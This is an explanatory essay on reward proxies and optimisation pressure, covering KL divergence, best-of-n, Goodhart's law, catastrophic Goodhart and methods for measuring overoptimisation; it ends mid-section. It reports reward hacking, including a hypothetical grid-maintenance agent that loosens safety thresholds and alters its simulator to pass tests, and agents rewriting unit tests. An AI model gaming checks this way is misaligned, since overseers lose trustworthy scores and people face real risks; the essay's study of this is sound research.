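# How far reward signals can be trusted as optimisation strengthens

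## What a reward proxy is and how optimisation pressure is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually a proxy for something harder to measure, and it can stop being a good guide as training continues. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a score learned from human comparisons of summaries. Light training against an early version of that score produced summaries that people liked better, but much heavier training produced summaries that people liked less, although the score predicted the opposite. One heavily trained model summarised a man's post about wanting to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and most of the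 published samples from that model ended in some variant of "pls halp".

A summary's **true reward** is how good it is by the standard the model's designers intended. Usually nobody can measure this directly, so training raises a **proxy reward**, a score used in its place. The model being trained is the **policy**, π(y|x), which assigns a probability to each possible output y given a prompt x. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a proxy as misspecified wherever it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs. A proxy that scores every output ten points too high does no harm because the order is unchanged, but one that scores a bad output above a good one pushes training towards the bad one.

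To see a proxy fail, an experimenter needs a second, more trusted score, called the **gold reward**, that the training process never uses. In the summarisation work, it came from human labellers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter model and trained smaller proxies on its labels. This makes large experiments affordable, but the gold reward then measures agreement with another model.

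### Where the score comes from

**Reward models.** Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers which of two summaries was better, and collected about 65,000 such comparisons. A reward model is a neural network, usually trained on comparisons like these, that gives each output a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the numbers to the verdicts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

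Under the formula, two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a reward of 4 can't be interpreted without knowing what ordinary outputs score. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also allows for inconsistent labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the score difference by a noise scale. The larger the scale, the less the labels reflect real differences in quality. This noise is considerable in practice. On a subset of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons,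 the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points.

**AI judges.** A judge gives the verdict that becomes the reward, and a language model can be the judge. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes giving a 72-billion-parameter model a response and a reference answer, then asking it to score the response. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares recording such a verdict as 1 or 0 with using the probability of the judge's first output token, which preserves some of the judge's uncertainty.

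A judge model can also replace the human labellers behind a reward model. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by an earlier DeepSeek model. The team had the judge compare each pair four times with the responses in random order, averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset. The team probably took these precautions because it expected a bias towards responses in a particular position and towards longer responses.

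For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Such a program is called a **verifier**, as is a model that does the same job. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that uses a very simple rule: the reward is +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known correct one, and −1 otherwise. For competition programming, DeepSeek-AI compiled the model's code and ran it against prepared test cases.

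A rule-based reward is still a proxy, even though a program applies the rule exactly. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit them, and the Qwen3 report credits well-designed rules with preventing such exploitation. That claim is too strong in general. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer ignores the steps, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound proof. The rule-based baseline in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* gives credit if the correct label appears in the answer; taken literally, that rule would also reward an answer listing several candidates.

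A single training run can combine these sources. One stage of Qwen3's training used rules, a judge model given reference answers, and a reward model fitted to human preferences, so it exposed the policy to the errors of all three.

### Two ways to apply pressure

**Optimisation pressure** is how strongly a procedure selects or trains for high proxy reward. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the **reference policy** π_ref, the policy as it stood before optimisation:

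$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy is at zero nats. If every output the new policy produces is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before, the policy has moved one nat.

**Best-of-n** leaves the model's parameters alone. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The conventional value for its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible outputs by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a random output is uniform. The highest of n draws then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives

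$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 8,192 | 9.01 | 1.00 | 8.01 |

Optimisation pressure therefore grows slowly with the number of samples. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples and reached about 10 nats. The policy that wrote the garbled summaries was at about 250 nats, which no feasible amount of sampling would reach.

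*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which moves the policy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely single output. For n = 100, the error is guaranteed to stay below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about one in two million. A paragraph of free text will usually meet this condition, but a one-word answer will not. The formula can also overstate the change when rewards are pass-or-fail. If a quarter of the reference outputs pass and ties break at random, best-of-n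 can never move the policy by more than log 4, about 1.39 nats.

The same paper shows that the output selected from n samples beats a fresh sample, as ranked by the proxy, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. At n = 100 that ceiling is 99%. Raising n to 8,192 adds less than one percentage point to the ceiling but more than doubles the KL divergence. The extra pressure selects among outputs that the proxy already ranks near the top.

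**Reinforcement learning** changes the policy itself. In DeepSeek-AI's version, the policy writes 16 answers to a question, each answer's reward counts relative to the average of the group, and an update makes the better answers more probable. Thousands of repetitions can carry the policy a long way, so designers often subtract a penalty for distance. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

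where r is the proxy reward and β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

The objective has an exact solution, the **exponential tilt**:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

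Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing the objective in terms of π\* gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* is the solution.

Suppose a flawed output has probability 1 in 1,000 under the reference policy, and the proxy mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies its weight by e⁵, about 148, and its share of outputs rises to 13%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its share rises to 96%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.5 nats in the first case and 6.4 nats in the second. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β, so a value of β copied from another project is a poor guide to optimisation pressure unless the reward scale is the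 same. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a KL divergence budget and maximising the proxy reward within it.

Practice has moved away from the textbook objective. *DAPO* drops the penalty on distance from the reference policy when training models to reason at length, arguing that these models have to move far from their starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty because it stabilises training and guards against spurious reward signals, but found that it can come to dominate and stall learning, and so resets the reference policy periodically. DeepSeek-AI used a small coefficient, 0.001, and replaced the reference every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. After a reset, the penalty no longer measures the policy's total distance from its starting point, so measuring that distance requires keeping a copy of the original policy.

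KL divergence is a limited measure of optimisation pressure, even when measured correctly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal average proxy reward, labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but the reinforcement-learned policy was further from its starting point. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but a limit found with best-of-n does not carry over to reinforcement learning.

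### Overoptimisation, reward hacking and overfitting

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes this wording to Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 rephrased an observation the economist Charles Goodhart had made about monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's own version, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Developers can't tell from either wording how much pressure a given measure can withstand.

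**Overoptimisation** is the range of optimisation pressure in which the proxy reward still rises while the true or gold reward falls. Researchers identify it by plotting the average of each reward against pressure.

**Reward hacking** is behaviour in which the policy earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing the task. DeepSeek-AI saw signs of it with the helpfulness reward model, as the reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, fell. Programming skill is not a gold reward for helpfulness, but the team took the drop as a warning and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

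The literature often uses "hacking" and "overoptimisation" interchangeably, but the difference matters in practice. A policy can hack a small share of its tasks while improving enough on the rest that the average true reward still rises, in which case there is hacking but not yet overoptimisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes a third concept, reward-seeking, which is a model's broader tendency to condition its behaviour on what it believes will earn reward. A model may learn one narrow hack without acquiring that tendency.

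Ordinary **overfitting** is a different problem. A reward model overfits when it learns accidents of its training comparisons, and fresh comparisons of the same kind expose the fault. Stiennon and colleagues describe their garbled summaries as overfitting, which is a natural word for it, since the policy had fitted itself to the peculiarities of one reward model. But fresh prompts alone would not have revealed the trouble, because the same reward model would have given the new summaries high scores too. A reward model can also pass its held-out test and still fail later, since the test contains outputs from before optimisation and the policy goes on to write quite different ones.

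This suggests an order of work for someone deciding whether to rely on a reward. They would first learn why proxies fail, because the cause determines which measurements are informative, then measure where the gold reward stops rising on a comparable task, and check their own reward for known faults before training on it. They can use those results to set a limit on optimisation pressure, and monitor the run to see whether the limit was right. The safe limit is sometimes too low for the policy to become useful, in which case they need to build a better reward. That may mean stronger program tests or a critic, which is a model that points out faults to the judge. Critics are part of scalable oversight, the methods by which a weaker overseer gives reliable feedback to a stronger model. For robots and image generators, a better reward often means using a vision-language model, which takes images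 or video together with text, as the judge.

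## Why a proxy that works under weak optimisation fails under strong optimisation

Subtracting an output's true value from its proxy score leaves an error, so any proxy fits the form

$$U = V + X$$

where U is the proxy score, V the true value and X the error. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends on how X is distributed and how it relates to V.

In the simplest case, V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. They contribute equally to the sum, so outputs with proxy score u have an average true value of u/2. Let mₙ be the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so best-of-n gives an average proxy score of √2·mₙ and an average true value of half that, mₙ/√2. With n = 100, mₙ is 2.51, the average proxy score is 3.55 and the average true value is 1.77. Half of the gain in proxy score comes from X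 and the other half is a real gain in V, so the average true value keeps rising as n grows.

The exponential tilt behaves the same way. With penalty coefficient β, it raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. The true value therefore grows as the square root of the KL divergence, and the proxy grows twice as fast. For normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can raise the average true reward by more than σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K nats, even with a perfect proxy. Optimising the noisy proxy here achieves 71% of that limit at every K.

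### A flaw in one output out of a thousand

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 from the reference policy is flawed, with a true value of −2 and a proxy score of 10. The rest are distributed as before. An ordinary output would have to be more than seven standard deviations above the mean to outscore a flawed one, so a flawed output gets the highest proxy score whenever the sample contains one.

For n = 100, the chance that the sample contains no flaw is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. In that case the winner's average true value is 1.77, as before. In the remaining 9.5% of cases it is −2. The expected true value is the weighted average, 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 2 = 1.41. The same steps give the other rows:

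| n | Chance of no flaw | True value if no flaw | Expected true value | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.09 | 0.990 × 1.09 − 0.010 × 2 = 1.06 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 1.77 | 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 2 = 1.41 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 2.29 | 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 2 = −0.42 | 8.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 2.72 | −2.00 | 10.00 |

The true value peaks at about 1.43 near n = 70 and falls back to zero at about n = 750. The proxy score rises throughout, and it rises fastest where the loss of true value is greatest.

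This flaw would be hard to detect with ordinary tests. It lowers the correlation between proxy and true value across the reference policy's outputs only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no flawed ones. Making the flaw rarer would help only modestly. If it occurred once in 10,000 outputs, selection would need roughly ten times as many samples to bring the true value back to zero, which is only about 2.3 more nats.

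### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy with no single identifiable flaw may still produce occasional enormous errors. A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. Power laws, unlike normal distributions, are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

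The proof constructs such a policy. Take the outputs that score above a high threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. Since each scores more than t, they add at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$$

Suppose the chance of scoring above t is t⁻³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces outputs scoring above t 1% of the time, up from one in a billion, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it produces outputs above this higher threshold 0.01% of the time, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. For a standard normal reward, log(1/P(U>t)) grows as t²/2, so raising the probability to 1% at t = 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

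A policy that stays close to the reference policy can't change a light-tailed true value by much. When the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies can therefore earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true value than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument does not require the error and the true value to be independent.

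A KL penalty can't rule these policies out. For a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z(x) in the exponential tilt is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no upper limit and no optimum. A hard cap on KL divergence keeps a light-tailed true value near its starting point, but that limits improvement as well as harm. Selecting every output above a proxy threshold also fails if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the reference average.

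Under stricter conditions, the penalty works as its designers hope. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. The normal example above is one such case.

The negative result proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Outputs with a probability of one in a billion rarely turn up in a training run, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds such policies depends on the training dynamics. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, although its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move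 more than 13 nats to raise its average reward by less than 0.03. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the space, but the evidence points towards light tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how much selection a heavy-tailed proxy can bear. They take a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add independent power-law error. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value rises, then drops back to where it started. Trouble begins when the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the true value's, which equals √(ρ⁻² − 1) for a correlation of ρ:

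| Correlation between proxy and true value | Strictest selection before trouble |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% |
| 0.99 | top 14% |
| 0.99995 | top 1% |

These figures apply only to this kind of error. With exponential error, the true value levels off and stays there. If the true value has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, very strict selection works extremely well, because outputs with extreme scores are then usually excellent. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to determine how strict selection can safely be.

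A proxy can also fail without heavy-tailed errors. The flaw in one output out of a thousand has a bounded score but still ruins selection, because the large error occurs only on bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler case in which the true value is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value, but very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The paper gives a limiting true value of 0, while the formula for normal tails gives 1. In both cases, the true value stops growing while the proxy rises without limit.

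Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Clipping rewards to a fixed range removes heavy tails but does not remove the dependence.

### Where dependent errors come from

**Omitted features.** *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a proxy that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but the proxy counts only the first two. The resource limit is that the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100.

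Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that nothing can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because it corrects an imbalance. As it continues, it reduces diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains in revenue and engagement, until the overall outcome is worse than at the start.

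Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a fixed state, the attributes the proxy omits end at their minimum. They also give conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns on each attribute. The theorem matters less where resources are plentiful or where the optimiser cannot affect the omitted attributes. If those attributes stay fixed, gains in a suitably chosen proxy are also gains in true value.

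**Outputs unlike the training data.** A reward model's training comparisons don't determine its scores for outputs unlike them. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely represented. KL divergence gives a sense of how quickly this happens. Seeing outputs typical of a policy K nats from the reference policy requires on the order of e^K samples from the reference policy. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats, and a 109-digit number at 250 nats, the divergence of the policy that produced Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries.

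Aouad and colleagues prove a related limit for a model in which the proxy doesn't generalise between responses. If M comparisons inform the proxy and a fraction p of all responses are admissible for a given prompt, the true reward can rise by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however large the KL budget. The best estimate for any response missing from the data is average quality, so selecting among these responses adds nothing. With 65,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 11.8 nats. A real reward model does generalise, which can extend its useful range but also produces confident errors that the theoretical model leaves out.

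A policy that acts in the world can alter the process that produces its score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a serious blackout grows.

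The change can also happen without any tampering. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them, and chose among 100,000 versions using a measure that underestimated this effect. The correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539 on the goal. In both examples the error depends partly on the policy, so we can't tell how large it will become from samples taken beforehand from the reference policy.

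### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy from 2018, which *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* both summarise, divides Goodhart's law into four variants. They map onto the causes above as follows:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection picks up error along with value | Independent normal error |
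| Extremal | The relation between proxy and value changes outside the usual range | Outputs unlike the reward model's training data |
| Causal | The proxy tracks a feature that accompanies value without producing it | Longer answers |
| Adversarial | An agent games the proxy | The agent that modifies its simulator |

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The case of traded-away features best fits the extremal variant, because total value rises with revenue up to the midpoint and falls afterwards. The recommender that shapes its users' tastes is closest to the causal variant, since nobody is gaming anything.

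The variants are defined by their causes, which don't determine how severe the failure will be. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example with normal distributions, the correction halves every score, which gives the expected true value but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. When the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the same variant can eliminate the entire benefit of selection.

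The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the change may be abrupt. The adversarial variant limits what we can learn from past experiments. Gao and colleagues judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately, and warned that the curves they measured might no longer hold once models could. By 2026, Marklund and colleagues were able to cite reports of agents modifying unit tests to raise benchmark scores.

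### Almost no proxy is safe at every strength

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy **hackable** if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that randomise their actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem.

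Their cleaning robot example shows why randomisation matters. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. If the robot can randomise, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and nothing otherwise, earns 1.2 on both measures, while always cleaning the attic and kitchen earns only 1 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward. Language models also randomise, since they normally sample their outputs.

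The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is linear: it is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some change in behaviour always raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem does not give the size of the loss or the chance that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they show that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies.

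*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less strict test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the thousand-output example is hackable by this definition, with a correlation of 0.67 and a final true value of −2. A proxy is not hackable if optimising it raises the true reward from 0 to 2 and then lowers it to 1, even though training past the peak loses half of the benefit. This test is therefore useful for deciding whether to optimise at all, but less useful for deciding when to stop.

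Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain the downturn geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a convex shape with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in a particular direction. Inside the shape, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. At a face, the path has to turn and follow the surface, where raising the proxy further may lower the true reward.

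A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Suppose a model has one unit of effort to divide between checking facts, x, and polishing prose, y, so x + y can't exceed 1. The true reward is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, so their gradients are only 37 degrees apart. Starting from no effort, steepest ascent on the proxy uses up the effort at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. By then the proxy has risen to 1.67 and the true reward to 1.33. After that, the proxy can rise only if polishing replaces fact-checking. It reaches 2 at x = 0 and y = 1, where the true reward has fallen to 1.

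Early training improves both the proxy and the true reward, and the two conflict only once the room for joint improvement is used up. The geometry is exact for environments with finitely many states and actions. For a language model trained by noisy gradient updates, it is only an analogy, but a useful one, because it explains how a proxy can track the true reward well early in training and later move against it. The geometry also suggests a rule for stopping early.

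### Catastrophe when there are very many outcomes

The downturns described so far vary in depth. Marklund and colleagues ask when a downturn becomes catastrophic, and how much information about the true reward a proxy must carry to prevent that. In their setting, the designer fixes in advance a proxy that depends only on outcomes, and an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment maximises it. Catastrophe means doing worse than a threshold set between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of a policy that knows nothing, such as an untrained network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower baseline is the value of competently maximising an arbitrary reward.

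In their simplest version, each outcome is independently safe with probability p_safe, and the agent can bring about each outcome with probability p_att. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. To achieve a safe outcome with probability at least v, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

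The agent usually can't attain the outcome that the proxy ranks highest, or the next one. If each outcome is attainable with probability p_att, the agent works down the ranking through about 1/p_att outcomes before reaching one it can attain. The designer needs all of those outcomes to be reliably safe, and so has to supply information about each.

For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that a safe proxy is out of reach, but this conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and v is one half. Each outcome then requires 2.33 bits, for a total of about 290 megabytes, well within the size of ordinary training datasets. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far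 rarer than that, and the terabytes needed to write an outcome down are a poor guide to how rare safe outcomes are.

The assumption of independence is the other weak point. If outcomes fall into groups whose members have the same true reward, the bound depends on how attainable a whole group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that such grouping helps little, but they assume that similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" might be attainable in almost any environment, which would make the bound small. The theorem also does not cover designers who update the reward during training. Marklund and colleagues say that it does not settle the case of a model that has stopped learning and no longer explicitly maximises a reward.

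Their paper's more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, is that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed baseline if optimisation is weak enough, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. So the catastrophe theorem applies to very strong optimisation, and is no reason to expect every consequentialist reward to cause harm at moderate strength.

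### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for all reward hacking, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The true reward depends on a rich set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator compresses these features into a simpler score, so different behaviours can receive the same score. Wang and colleagues attribute hacking to three forces: this compression, optimisation that drives the policy towards the evaluator's blind spots, and co-adaptation, in which the policy and evaluator adjust to each other and come to share blind spots.

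The hypothesis is useful for sorting cases. It distinguishes four levels at which a policy can exploit a reward:

| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Wordiness, flattery |
| Representation | Shortcuts the score can't distinguish from real work | Invented reasoning with a correct answer |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge | Manipulating a model that grades answers |
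| Environment | The tools and channels that produce the score | Rewriting tests |

These levels help an engineer decide where to look, because a better judge does not stop an agent from editing its own tests.

Compression does not fully explain the downturn. A downturn can occur without compression, as in the fact-checking and polishing example, where the proxy includes both features but weights them wrongly. The explanation also cannot just be that the evaluator reduces many features to one number, because the true reward in Wang and colleagues' formula does that too.

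Compression is not enough to explain the failure either. Suppose a sound proof and an invented one receive the same score. The exponential tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference policy. Something else has to make the invented proof relatively more likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts take less computation, which may well be true of real training, but then the difference in computation explains the shift towards invented proofs. Co-adaptation isn't necessary for the failure, since Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse when optimised against a reward model that did not change during the run.

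Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising under an information bottleneck. They don't give a measure of compression or say how much optimisation it should take for hacking to begin. Almost any observation is therefore consistent with their hypothesis, because an imperfect proxy that has not failed may not have been optimised strongly enough yet.

Sharper versions of these claims could be tested. Experimenters could score the same task with either one overall verdict or many separate criteria, hold the judge and the optimisation pressure fixed, and check whether the finer score delays the fall in gold reward. They could also reward sound and invented proofs identically and vary only how much effort the sound ones take. If the hypothesis is right, the policy should drift further towards invention as the difference in effort grows. The claim that policies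 move from exploiting surface features towards exploiting the environment as they become more capable would be wrong if agents began rewriting tests before they learned to exploit a judge's preference for long answers.

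## Measuring where more optimisation stops helping

Theory can explain why a proxy fails, but it doesn't give the KL divergence at which a particular proxy will fail. Developers have to find that by experiment, and the standard method uses a gold reward:

1. Choose a gold reward, usually a large reward model, and keep it out of the optimisation.
2. Sample responses from the reference policy, pair them up, and have the gold model label the better response in each pair.
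3. Train proxies of several sizes on different amounts of this data.
4. Optimise against each proxy at increasing pressure, by raising n or by training for longer, and score the outputs with both rewards.
5. Plot both averages against KL divergence. The gold curve's peak marks the most pressure that is useful with that proxy.

The gold model needs to be more capable than the proxies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model was adequate for policies and proxies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the team switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for those of around 3 billion.

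An experimenter can estimate best-of-n results for different values of n from one large pool of responses per prompt. For each n, they take every possible subset of size n and average the gold scores of the responses with the highest proxy score in each subset. With four responses and n = 2, there are six subsets. Best-of-n selects the response with the highest proxy score in three of them, the second-highest in two and the third-highest in one, so their gold scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The highest point of a noisy curve tends to overstate the real maximum, so it is safer to choose n on one set of prompts and measure the gold reward on another.

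### The original measurements

Gao and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, using GPT-3 models on a broad range of written instructions. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher, and the team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. As optimisation against the proxies increased, the gold reward rose and then fell.

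The curves take a simple form when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

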